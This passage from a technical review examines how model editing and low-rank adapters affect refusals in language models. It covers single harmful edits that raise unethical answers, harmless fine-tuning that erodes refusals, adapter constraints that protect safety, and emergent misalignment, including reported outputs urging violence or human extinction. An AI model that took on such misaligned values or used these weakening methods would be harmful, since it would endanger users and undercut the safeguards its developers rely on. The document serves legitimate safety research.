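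ToxiGen is especially uninformative here. It has two possible answers, and both models scored about 50% before any editing, so the test could hardly show a loss of ability. Several badly damaged models in the full table scored exactly 56.67% or 43.33%, which add up to 100%, as they would if one model labeled every statement hateful and another labeled none hateful. The apparent improvements after heavy editing probably come from this kind of failure, and Li, Liu and colleagues also suspect that they reflect disruption of the model.

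TruthfulQA has a similar weakness. After 100 ROME edits, Llama could no longer answer MMLU questions, yet its TruthfulQA score was within half a point of the original. The drops after 50 ROME edits came with large losses in general ability, so they don't show a separate loss of safety.

The clearest result is for MEMIT on Llama, where TruthfulQA fell by 5.5 points after 100 edits while MMLU hardly changed. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. The model had become more likely to choose a common falsehood, which fits Anand's finding of damage beyond the edited facts. With MEND, the scores changed little even after 1,000 edits, so the damage depends on more than the number of edits. But MEND's edits often failed in tests by Yang and colleagues, with a success rate of 33% on Llama-2-7B, so the scores may have been stable partly because MEND changed the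 model less.

Few studies directly test how harmless factual edits affect refusal. Newer work has mostly studied other questions. Anand measured how models weigh evidence, and Mao and colleagues tested edits that insert false, biased or harmful content. A suitable test would take little work, because researchers could reuse the edited models from any existing study and give them a few hundred harmful requests, plain and reworded, along with harmless requests that sound harmful.

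### One edit with harmful content

The content of an edit is easier to isolate. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024), Hazra, Layek and colleagues used ROME to store one harmful answer in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then asked the edited model other harmful questions, on both the same topic and different ones, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were unethical.

The questions came from two sets. One covers six sensitive topics, including hate speech and violence. The other covers ten broad subjects, such as health and history. The table gives the percentage of unethical answers, averaged over the topics in each set.

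| Test questions | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topics, same as the edit | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| Sensitive topics, different from the edit | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| Broad subjects, same as the edit | 21.7 | 24.8 |
| Broad subjects, different from the edit | 21.9 | 22.2 |

The rate doubled for questions on the same sensitive topic as the edit but hardly changed for questions on other topics. The same edited models answered both kinds of question, so neither the number of edits nor the layer can explain the difference. It must come from how closely a question resembles the edit, as the formula for ROME would predict. The results for broad subjects also fit this explanation, since two harmful questions about history may have little in common.

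After edits on sensitive topics, 14.1% of answers to questions on other topics went from acceptable to unethical, and 11.8% went the other way. The edits evidently disturbed many answers outside their own topic, but the overall change there was small because these shifts mostly cancelled out. MMLU scores stayed within about 0.3 points of the original 46.9%, so general-ability tests would not have revealed the damage on the edited topic.

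The size of the effect depends on the model and the method. Hazra and colleagues found that on the sensitive topics, one ROME edit raised the average rate from 16.2% to 24.2% in Gemma-7B but only from 30.0% to 32.8% in Mistral-7B. Some edits lowered the rate, including one topic where Mistral's fell from 47.2% to 23.5%. MEMIT raised Llama's rate from 28.0% to 35.0%, a much smaller increase than ROME's. Hazra and colleagues did not test a harmless edit for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the change comes from rewriting the matrix at all, regardless of the edit's content.

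### Edits that change moral judgments

Other studies report wider effects on values. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited how models act in a moral dilemma or judge an action. For example, an edit might make a model claim too much credit for a group project or share it fairly. They used ROME, fine-tuning of selected weights, and a method that only adds text to the prompt. Their benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets.

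A single edit toward good behavior raised the share of morally correct answers across other scenarios, and a single edit toward bad behavior lowered it. The two methods that change weights had larger effects than prompting. Answers to questions about justice and virtue changed the most, and answers to questions about duties changed the least.

This looks like a much broader effect than the one Hazra and colleagues found. The tests may account for part of the difference. Many of the moral questions share a format and allow only two short answers, so an edit that makes one of those answers more likely could change the results on hundreds of scenarios without changing the model's values. If each answer is correct half the time, a model that always picked the same one would score 50%. That could explain a fall from a high score toward 50%, but not a rise well above it. The benchmark's open-ended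 questions are better evidence because the model must describe what it would do in its own words.

Tests of general ability again showed no sign of a problem. In Llama-3-8B, ROME edits changed scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.2 points on average. One of those tests may have been too easy, though, because the unedited model scored 99.6% on grade-school mathematics, which is surprisingly high for its size.

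Bias can also spread between categories. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, summarize an experiment in which researchers edited Llama 3 to store a single sentence expressing gender bias. The model then became more biased in most of the other categories, which included race, religion and disability. The result resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads to broad harmful behavior, but the edit used only one sentence rather than a training set.

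### Editing a model to be less toxic

The same tools can strengthen refusal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, edit a model with a single harmful request, a safe answer and an unsafe one. Their method, DINM, runs the model on both answers and picks the layer where the activations differ most:

ℓ = the layer that maximizes ‖h_ℓ(safe answer) − h_ℓ(unsafe answer)‖

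It then adjusts only the last matrix of that layer's MLP block, for a few steps of gradient descent. The loss has two parts:

L = c × L_edit + L_keep

L_edit falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. L_keep penalizes changes elsewhere by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and original models on a harmless request. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike ROME, DINM can change the matrix in many directions at once. DINM also appends a sentence to every request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

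The tests measured how often the model gave a safe answer to five kinds of harmful prompt: the one used for the edit, the same request without its adversarial wording, and prompts with a new request, a new adversarial wording, or both. The average rate rose from 43.7% to 88.6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 46.1% to 96.6% in the base version of Mistral-7B. One edit worked across all nine categories of harm in the benchmark.

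Edited models also sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, and often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues say question answering declined because the edit taught the model to respond as in its one example, but their ablations suggest a different main cause. The table shows results for Mistral, where higher is better in every column.

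| Version | Safe answers (%) | Question answering (%) | Summarization score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1 | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.3 |
| Added sentence only | 71.6 | 40.8 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Edit only | 80.3 | 50.6 | 17.6 | 4.7 |
| Edit and sentence | 96.6 | 47.5 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Edit in a random layer, and sentence | 67.9 | 48.9 | 11.1 | 5.3 |

The sentence alone lowered question answering by more than ten points. The edit alone lowered it by less than one point and slightly improved summarization, but it reduced fluency, which is consistent with the repetition. In Llama, too, most of the loss in question answering and summarization appeared with the sentence alone. A developer could drop the sentence and keep most of the gain in safety, at least on these tests. But the tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, where excessive refusal usually appears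 first, so the edit could reduce helpfulness more than these results show.

The effect of DINM's single edit spread across nine categories, while the effects of the harmful edits by Hazra and colleagues stayed mostly within their topic. The methods differ, but the kind of answer each edit teaches may also matter. Refusals of different requests begin with similar words, and the safe answers in this benchmark all open with an apology, so an edit that makes such an opening more likely can affect any request. Harmful answers are mostly specific to their subject, so less of what an edit changes applies to other topics. If this explanation is right, edits that strengthen refusal will tend to affect harmless requests too, and edits that weaken it will tend to do the most damage on topics close to their own content.

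### Does the layer matter?

The last row of the DINM table is the most direct evidence on the choice of layer. Mistral gave fewer safe answers when a randomly chosen layer was edited than with the added sentence alone. In Llama, moving the edit to a random layer lowered safe answers from 88.6% to 80.3% and question answering from 53.4% to 45.3%. Editing the wrong layer had less benefit and more side effects, so weaker editing alone cannot explain the loss.

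It is less clear that the middle layers were the right place to edit. DINM chooses a layer by comparing raw distances between activations, and activations usually grow longer with depth, so the rule probably favors late layers. If so, the results are slight evidence for late edits when adding refusals. They aren't evidence about where to edit facts, whose keys may only be available in earlier layers.

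MEMIT made a factual edit by changing five matrices, each in a different layer, and Anand applied different subsets of those changes to the original model. Any one change alone left the spread of M between 97% and 103% of its original size, while all five together reduced it to 62%. Removing any one from the full set recovered about half of the lost spread. The damage therefore came from the combination, and testing each layer alone would have missed it. However, one layer's change may be too weak to store the new facts. As with steering, side effects are comparable only when the benefit is the same.

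Editing the middle layers looks risky for refusals, since random vectors do the most harm there. A factual edit is more selective than a random vector, because it acts mainly on keys that resemble its subject. It is not yet known whether that selectivity is enough to protect refusals, but one experiment could largely settle the question. Researchers would store the same harmless facts at early, middle and late layers, adjust the edits so that they succeed equally often at each depth, and count refusals after 1, 10 and 100 edits. Repeating this with ethically loaded facts would separate the effect of content from the effects of layer and number of edits.

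## Adapters trained on harmless data

A knowledge edit targets one fact, but training a low-rank adapter can change how a model responds to any prompt, and may alter behavior that the training examples don't cover. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that safety-trained models refused fewer harmful requests after further training on ordinary instructions with no harmful examples. Later tests of adapters have found that refusals can drop sharply, drop slightly or increase.

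### Results that disagree

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained rank-32 adapters to make models report when a steering vector had been added to their activations. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The other half asked the model whether it noticed an injected concept, usually with a steering vector present. Before the training, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 1 of 100 harmful requests. Afterwards it complied with 23, without any steering.

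*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports the opposite for a smaller model. Training an adapter for Llama-3.2-3B in one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 82% to 95%. The same training hardly affected Qwen3-4B, whose rate went from 100% to 99%.

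In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for four models on Alpaca, and for one of those models on commonsense questions too. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The adapters in the first six rows have rank 32.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Steering detection and Alpaca | 1 | 23 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0 | 31.7 |
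| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Commonsense questions | 0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Alpaca | 0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 47.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 18 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 0 | 1 |

The amount of training probably explains some of the disagreement. The steering-detection adapter was trained on 13,656 examples four times, or about 55,000 in all. One pass over Alpaca covers about 52,000 examples. The survey's adapters were trained on only 5,000, so training had less chance to change anything.

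Llama-2-7B-Chat lost far more refusals after training on Alpaca than after training on commonsense questions. Alpaca trains a model to start answering whatever the user asks. Since refusal depends heavily on the first words of the response, that habit may carry over to harmful requests. Short answers to commonsense questions teach the habit less directly. But the commonsense set is also smaller, with 15,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of content from that of quantity.

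The effect on safety depends on the model, even when the data and training settings stay the same. Training on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers by 31.7 points in Llama-2-7B-Chat but by 7.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In the HeadEdit comparison, the same adapter training weakened refusals in two models and strengthened them in a third.

The gain in Llama-3.2-3B may partly come from the scoring. The survey reports that the untrained model refused 82% of requests in this test, 74% in another test with 50 requests, and at most 2% on a set of jailbreak prompts. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model answered only 2.7% of the plainly worded harmful requests in the benchmark AdvBench, so it refused about 97%. The scoring pattern in *CSULoRA* recognizes refusals that use "can't", while a related test in the survey looked for words such as "sorry"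 and "cannot". If the survey's list missed short refusals such as "I can't help with that", the untrained model refused more often than its score suggests, and training that only changed the wording would look like a gain in safety. Reading the 18 answers scored as harmful would show whether any were missed refusals.

The result for Qwen2.5-32B has a similar weakness. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also sorted answers by their wording, so confused answers could count as compliance. Confusion is plausible because the same training cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, although the Qwen models lost less. They also didn't train an adapter on Alpaca alone for the same time, so we can't tell whether the ordinary instructions or the steering-detection task caused the damage.

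The best-supported case is still the oldest model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained rank-8 adapters for it on Alpaca, with a lower learning rate and five passes, and found an attack success rate of 25.2%, close to what Li, Si and colleagues found with a different judge. For newer models, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the effect of harmless data as inconsistent across datasets and training settings. A developer can't assume that harmless training is safe, but the 2023 finding doesn't predict whether a given adapter will reduce refusal, or by how much.

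### How harmless examples reach refusals

Li, Si and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why harmless training can affect refusals at all. Let X be the activations that enter a weight matrix W during training on harmless text, and let ΔW be the adapter's update. The matrix's output is

Y = (W + ΔW)X

If G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to Y, the gradient with respect to ΔW is GXᵀ. Now suppose that some part of W, called W_s, supports refusals. Its overlap with the gradient is

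W_s(GXᵀ)ᵀ = (W_sX)Gᵀ

The overlap is certain to be zero if W_sX is zero, which means that harmless text never activates the part of the matrix that supports refusals. But according to earlier work that Li, Si and colleagues cite, harmless text does activate this part in real models, so training on such text will usually change how that part behaves.

They also prove a lower bound on the size of the overlap, but the bound is the product of ‖W_sX‖ and the smallest singular value of G, which can be close to zero. Under this argument, an update that overlaps with W_s could either strengthen or weaken refusals, so a gain like the one in Llama-3.2-3B would not contradict it.

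To look for the change in a real model, the researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognize harmful requests paired with safe answers. When they applied the same classifiers to the model with an adapter, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points at every layer. The adapter had clearly changed the activations, but it had not necessarily destroyed the information in them. A classifier fitted to the old activations would also lose accuracy if the information had only moved to other directions. Retraining the classifiers on the new activations would distinguish these cases.

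### Does a higher rank do more damage?

Raising an adapter's rank, which lets it change a matrix in more directions, did not consistently increase harmful answers. When Li, Si and colleagues doubled the rank from 16 to 32, the rate of harmful answers after Alpaca training rose from 23.7% to 31.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but fell in the other three models, including from 82.5% to 71.7% in Mistral. After training on commonsense questions, the rates at ranks 16, 32 and 64 were 7.8%, 5.8% and 8.5%.

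Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) studied the reverse problem and proposed a theory of when rank should matter. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, they trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests while trying to preserve their ability in mathematics, science and coding. Training all the weights made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Training adapters made them about as safe with little loss in reasoning, and a rank of 1 was enough.

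They explain this with a simplified linear model that first learns an old task and then, through an adapter, a new one. If the adapter's rank r is at least the rank r_new that the new task needs, the loss on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r_new) / d_old

C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely. The intrinsic dimension, d_old, measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. Suppose refusing needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 8, a surplus of 7. The bound is then 6% of C if the old ability has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, and 45% if it has one of 15.5. Both values come from the paper's simulations. Reasoning presumably involves many directions, so it can tolerate some surplus rank.

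When a developer trains an adapter on harmless data, refusal becomes the old ability to preserve. Refusal seems to depend on few directions, so under the formula even a small amount of surplus rank could do great damage. But a complex new task may use all the rank it gets, which could explain why the measurements show no trend. The formula is at most a rough guide here, because the theory behind it also assumes that the old and new tasks use perpendicular sets of inputs. That assumption conflicts with the explanation from Li, Si and colleagues, who attribute the loss of refusals to harmless text activating the weights that support refusal.

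### Early, middle or late layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also compared places to put the adapter. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, which has 48 layers. In each version, they added rank-one adapters to 16 layers, on one matrix in each layer's MLP block. The early set was layers 5 to 20, the middle set 17 to 32 and the late set 25 to 40. They trained each version for ten epochs, measured safety and reasoning after every epoch, and kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both.

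The middle set gave the best combinations. It matched adapters in all 48 layers on the mathematics and science tests and was slightly worse on coding, while the early and late sets were clearly worse. The refusal direction tends to be easiest to find in the middle of a model, so the middle layers are also a plausible place to add refusals. But the sets overlap, with half of the late set also in the middle set, and no version adapted only the last eight layers.

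Safety seems to be located elsewhere in the work on AlignGuard-LoRA, a method for protecting safety during later training. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) show that changes critical for alignment were concentrated in layers 25 to 30 of a 30-layer model, while changes for the new task were mostly in layers 12 to 20.

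They identify critical directions with the Fisher information matrix,

F = average of (∇L)(∇L)ᵀ

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change in the weights affects the loss most. AlignGuard-LoRA penalizes updates along them. But L is the loss on the new task, so F by itself finds directions that matter for that task, not for refusals. The link to safety comes from a separate check, in which updates with even small components along these directions reduced refusals of harmful requests.

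The two findings don't really conflict. Xue and Mirzasoleiman asked where an adapter can add refusals without harming reasoning, while Das and colleagues asked which parts of an update made for another purpose put safety at risk. A layer could be a poor place to teach refusal even if later training there easily disrupts it. The layers also barely overlap. The last six of 30 layers correspond to roughly layers 39 to 48 of a 48-layer model, and the late set in the Qwen experiment stopped at 40.

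Which layers appear dangerous also depends on the measure researchers use. Ao and colleagues compared two ways of ranking adapter layers by how far each layer departs from the changes that safety training made. Cosine similarity mostly flagged the first and last layers, while their own distance measure flagged layers throughout the model.

None of these studies shows where a developer should put an adapter for a harmless task. To find out, researchers would need to train adapters in early, middle and late layers on the same data until each had learned the task equally well, and then count refusals.

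### Constraining the adapter

Several methods try to protect refusals by altering the adapter's update. Most of them start from a projection P, which picks out the part of the update that lies in an estimated safety subspace, a set of directions thought to matter for safety. The altered update can then be written as

ΔW′ = a PΔW + b (I − P)ΔW

where a and b set how much to keep of the parts inside and outside the subspace. The methods choose these numbers very differently:

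- SaLoRA sets a to 0 and b to 1. It removes the part inside the subspace so that training cannot disturb it.
- CSULoRA does nearly the reverse. It keeps the part inside and shrinks the part outside.
- Safe LoRA, an older method, keeps only the part inside, in the layers that depart furthest from the subspace.
- SPLoRA, the method of Ao and colleagues, deletes the whole adapter from the layers that depart furthest and leaves the others alone.

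SaLoRA and CSULoRA can make opposite choices because they estimate different subspaces. For SaLoRA, Li, Si and colleagues run about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the model and record the outputs of each matrix. The 32 main directions of those outputs form the subspace, and the adapter may not change the outputs along them. For CSULoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues subtract the weights of the base model from those of the safety-trained model. The main directions of the difference show where safety training moved the weights, and the team treats further movement along them as safe.

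That assumption has a weakness, because a projection keeps the same share of an update as of its exact opposite. An update that exactly reversed safety training would lie almost entirely inside CSULoRA's subspace, so the method would barely change it. The method can work only if real training rarely produces such a reversal.

CSULoRA also decides how strongly to shrink each part by comparing sizes. It applies one projection to a matrix's inputs and another to its outputs, which divides the update into four blocks. The block inside both subspaces stays as it is. Every other block b is multiplied by

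γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b / E_ref)

where E_b is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the protected block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the protected block has 10% of the total and the others have 20%, 20% and 50%. E_ref is then 15%, so the method multiplies the two smaller blocks by 0.43 and the largest by 0.23. The whole update ends up 45% as long as before.

Some of CSULoRA's benefit could therefore come simply from weakening the adapter. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that weakening alone can restore math accuracy lost in training. When they multiplied the steering-detection adapter for Gemma-2-9B by 0.7, the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics recovered from 13.0% to 66.5%, while its detection rate fell from 95% to 77%. They did not measure refusals at that setting. A fair test of CSULoRA would compare it with an adapter scaled down evenly to the same length.

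SPLoRA's choice of layers is harder to interpret. The method uses the formula P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, where M is the difference between the safety-trained and base weights. If M is square and invertible, P is the identity matrix, so no update would depart from the subspace P projects onto. The ranking of layers probably depends on how the software approximates the formula.

### Results with harmless and partly harmful data

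In its developers' tests, SaLoRA prevented most of the safety damage from training on harmless data. With rank-32 adapters trained on Alpaca, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 31.7% to 4.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 8.7% to 1.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Mistral, the rate fell from 71.7% to 36.5%, below the 47.8% measured before adapter training. The survey found the same tendency in Llama-3.2-3B, where the refusal rate was 82% before training, 95% with a plain adapter and 99% with SaLoRA.

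A constraint meant to preserve refusals should return a model to its original refusal rate, but Mistral and Llama-3.2-3B refused more often than they did originally. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that training weakens other features, leaving those for safety relatively stronger. If so, the models may also refuse more harmless requests, which neither study measured. The SaLoRA tests may also overstate how well the protection works on other kinds of request, because they drew requests from AdvBench both to estimate the subspace and to measure safety.

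SaLoRA appears to reduce performance on the new task only slightly, if at all. After training on commonsense questions at rank 32, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.3% on eight tests with SaLoRA and 60.5% with a plain adapter. SaLoRA's higher average comes entirely from one test, HellaSwag, and it was slightly worse on average on the other seven. SaLoRA also needs a special starting point for the adapter's weights. Without it, the model learned less than with a plain adapter.

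Ao and colleagues report that SPLoRA reduced the rate of harmful answers from 25.2% to 4.6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca. To see how many adapter layers to remove, they used a different data mixture and found that removing 5, 10, 15 or 20 layers gave attack success rates of 7.9%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 8.6%. The rate rose after ten layers, although removing more should bring the model closer to its original 5.2% if the method removes the most harmful layers first. A comparison with removing ten randomly chosen layers would show how much the method's ranking of layers contributes.

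Even a small share of harmful examples makes the test much harder. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 harmful examples and 19,000 instructions with detailed constraints. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, then the score for following instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7 / 73.6 | 2.5 / 76.5 |
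| Plain adapter | 60.6 / 83.0 | 48.9 / 84.4 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 / 81.6 | 54.6 / 85.0 |
| SPLoRA | 52.3 / 81.2 | 50.2 / 86.8 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.5 / 81.8 | 49.2 / 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 / 80.9 | 4.0 / 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 / 79.2 | 1.4 / 85.8 |

CSULoRA reduced the rate of harmful answers below its original level on both Gemma and Llama. It kept all of the improvement in instruction following on Gemma and 60% of it on Llama. The other methods mostly failed, though Safe LoRA worked on only one of the two models.

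CSULoRA's developers ran the comparison and used default or recommended settings for the other methods, which somewhat favors CSULoRA. They gave SaLoRA, for instance, 64 safety examples instead of about 300. Ao and colleagues had found much better results for SPLoRA when they mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 from Alpaca. SPLoRA reduced attack success from 80.8% to 7.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 85.3% to 14.3% in Gemma-7B.

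In the survey's independent experiments, SaLoRA also performed poorly on mixed data. Training plain adapters on data with 5% harmful examples raised attack success to 96% in Llama-3.2-3B and 94% in Qwen3-4B, and SaLoRA lowered these rates only to 84% and 88%. It appears to protect refusals from accidental damage but not from examples that directly teach a model to comply. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not report how CSULoRA performs on purely harmless data.

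### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

The constrained adapters are based on the idea that a small, identifiable part of the weights controls safety. An influential source for this idea is *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), in which Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the weights most important to refusals and found that they were sparse. The idea also fits the success of rank-one safety training and the finding that a single direction in the activations can switch refusal on or off.

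However, to protect safety without impairing useful learning, a projection also requires that damage to refusals occur through the estimated subspace and that the model be able to learn the useful behavior without using that subspace.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such subspaces are specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed each model, then trained the models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. About the same share of each new update lay along those directions. When they kept only that part of an update, it had more effect than an equally large part along random directions, both in improving mathematics and in making the models more harmful.

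Next, the researchers trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the main safety directions. On these models, this reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, but it reduced accuracy in mathematics faster. They repeated the analysis for individual layers and found none where they could cleanly separate safety from useful learning.

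The researchers also compared whole subspaces, using a score that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The largest overlap was between the updates from mathematics training and harmful training. In models trained only for safety, it was between the mathematics and safety updates. If safety had its own region, the safety and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because harmful training undoes safety training.

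Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in either weights or activations, but their evidence does not establish this for activations. They compared the main directions of activations on mathematics problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. But two groups of activations can share every direction and still be easy to separate. For example, if harmful prompts lie near +1 on a line and harmless ones near −1, both groups span the same line, so their overlap is 1, yet a threshold at 0 separates them. The refusal direction is a difference of this kind, and a score that averages over many directions could easily miss it.

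Their results are a stronger challenge for weights, but SaLoRA and CSULoRA complicate their interpretation. SaLoRA blocks only 32 output directions in each matrix, under 1% of the total in a model with a width of 4,096, yet it prevented most of the loss of refusals after harmless training. That suggests much of the accidental damage passes through a small subspace. The directions need not be specific to safety, since the strongest outputs on harmful requests may also be among the strongest on any text. SaLoRA failed on partly harmful data, which indicates that training can weaken refusals through other directions when the examples reward compliance.

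CSULoRA removed nearly all the harm while keeping most or all of the gain in following instructions, which is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between the two. It uses a milder correction than the projections Ponkshe and colleagues tested, and it was tested on different models and a different task. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe their subspace as a proxy that may be noisy and mixed up with other learning.

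The evidence so far suggests that a few directions strongly influence refusals and that protecting them can limit accidental damage. But these directions also serve other purposes, and changing them is not the only way to weaken refusals. A direct test would be to run SaLoRA with 32 randomly chosen directions, and again with the 32 main directions of the outputs on harmless text. If either version protected refusals as well as the original does, the benefit would not depend on having found a subspace for safety.

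## Rank-one adapters that change a model's values

Training on a narrow harmful task can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), the answers did not mention the flaw or state a harmful intent.

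The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes some answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick money and others that argued for wiping out humanity. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

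The rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues picked the eight for their interesting answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material.

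### A steering vector with a variable strength

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with text instead of code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it, according to Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. At rank one, the adapter's two thin matrices shrink to a single column b and a single row aᵀ. For an input x, the adapted matrix returns

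W′x = Wx + s (aᵀx) b

where s is a fixed scaling constant. The added part always lies along b, and the single number aᵀx sets its size. If W is the last matrix of an MLP block, its output goes straight into the residual stream, so the adapter acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. In Qwen2.5-14B the stream is 5,120 numbers wide. If the MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide, the adapter has 25,600 numbers, about two millionths of the model's weights.

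Real adapters are much less selective than they could be. In principle, training could choose a so that aᵀx is large on medical questions and near zero on everything else. But *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured what trained adapters add at each matrix, across nine behaviors and 18 models, and found that a vector identical for every input accounted for 89% of the added squared length on average. In a rank-one adapter, that share would mean that the strength aᵀx typically varies by only about 35% of its mean.

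Adapters trained on 17 tasks had the same average constant share, but the share fell with depth, from above 99% in the first tenth of the layers to between 84 and 87% for the MLP and attention-output matrices in the last tenth. Adapters in late layers are therefore somewhat more selective, though most of what they add is still the same for every text.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reran the single-adapter experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. At intervals during training, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions, and the number of misaligned answers again rose sharply. Their adapter had a scaling constant of 256, so an update with very few parameters can still have a large effect.

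They did not reproduce Turner and colleagues' further finding that the adapter's direction turns suddenly as misalignment appears. The direction did turn sharply at about step 200, but the rise in misaligned answers happened at a different time.

Rao and colleagues also tested their models on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and saw no strong change. A model can evidently keep refusing harmful requests while giving harmful answers to harmless questions, so a test of refusals alone would miss the problem.

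### Removing the misalignment direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the change in the model's activations. They calculated the difference between average activations at layer 24 and erased the direction of that difference while the model ran. Nadaf reports that this cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% when the direction was erased at every layer, or to 4% when it was erased only at layer 24. Erasing the same direction in models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers.

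The adapter itself hardly writes along this direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.04, not far above the 0.014 typical of random directions in a space of that size. When the researchers removed the direction from the adapter's update, the rate fell only from 17% to 13%. Later layers must therefore produce most of the misalignment direction from an update that points elsewhere. Screening the adapter for overlap with a known harmful direction would have found almost nothing. Similarly, removing the refusal component from trait vectors left most of their effect on refusals in place.

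The direction also doesn't carry over to every case. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different data. The directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Erasing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Erasing the insecure-code direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

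Much of the difference may come from format. In the medical, financial and sports data, people ask for advice, and their questions resemble the open questions in the tests. When the researchers changed only the format of a dataset, from advice to code or the reverse, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%.

Among 822 prompts, those farther from the training data in the original model's activations drew less harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The effect is broad but weakens with distance, much as a factual edit mostly affects keys that resemble its subject.

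### Why training finds the broad solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become misaligned more broadly. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that the broad solution reaches a lower training loss than the narrow one.

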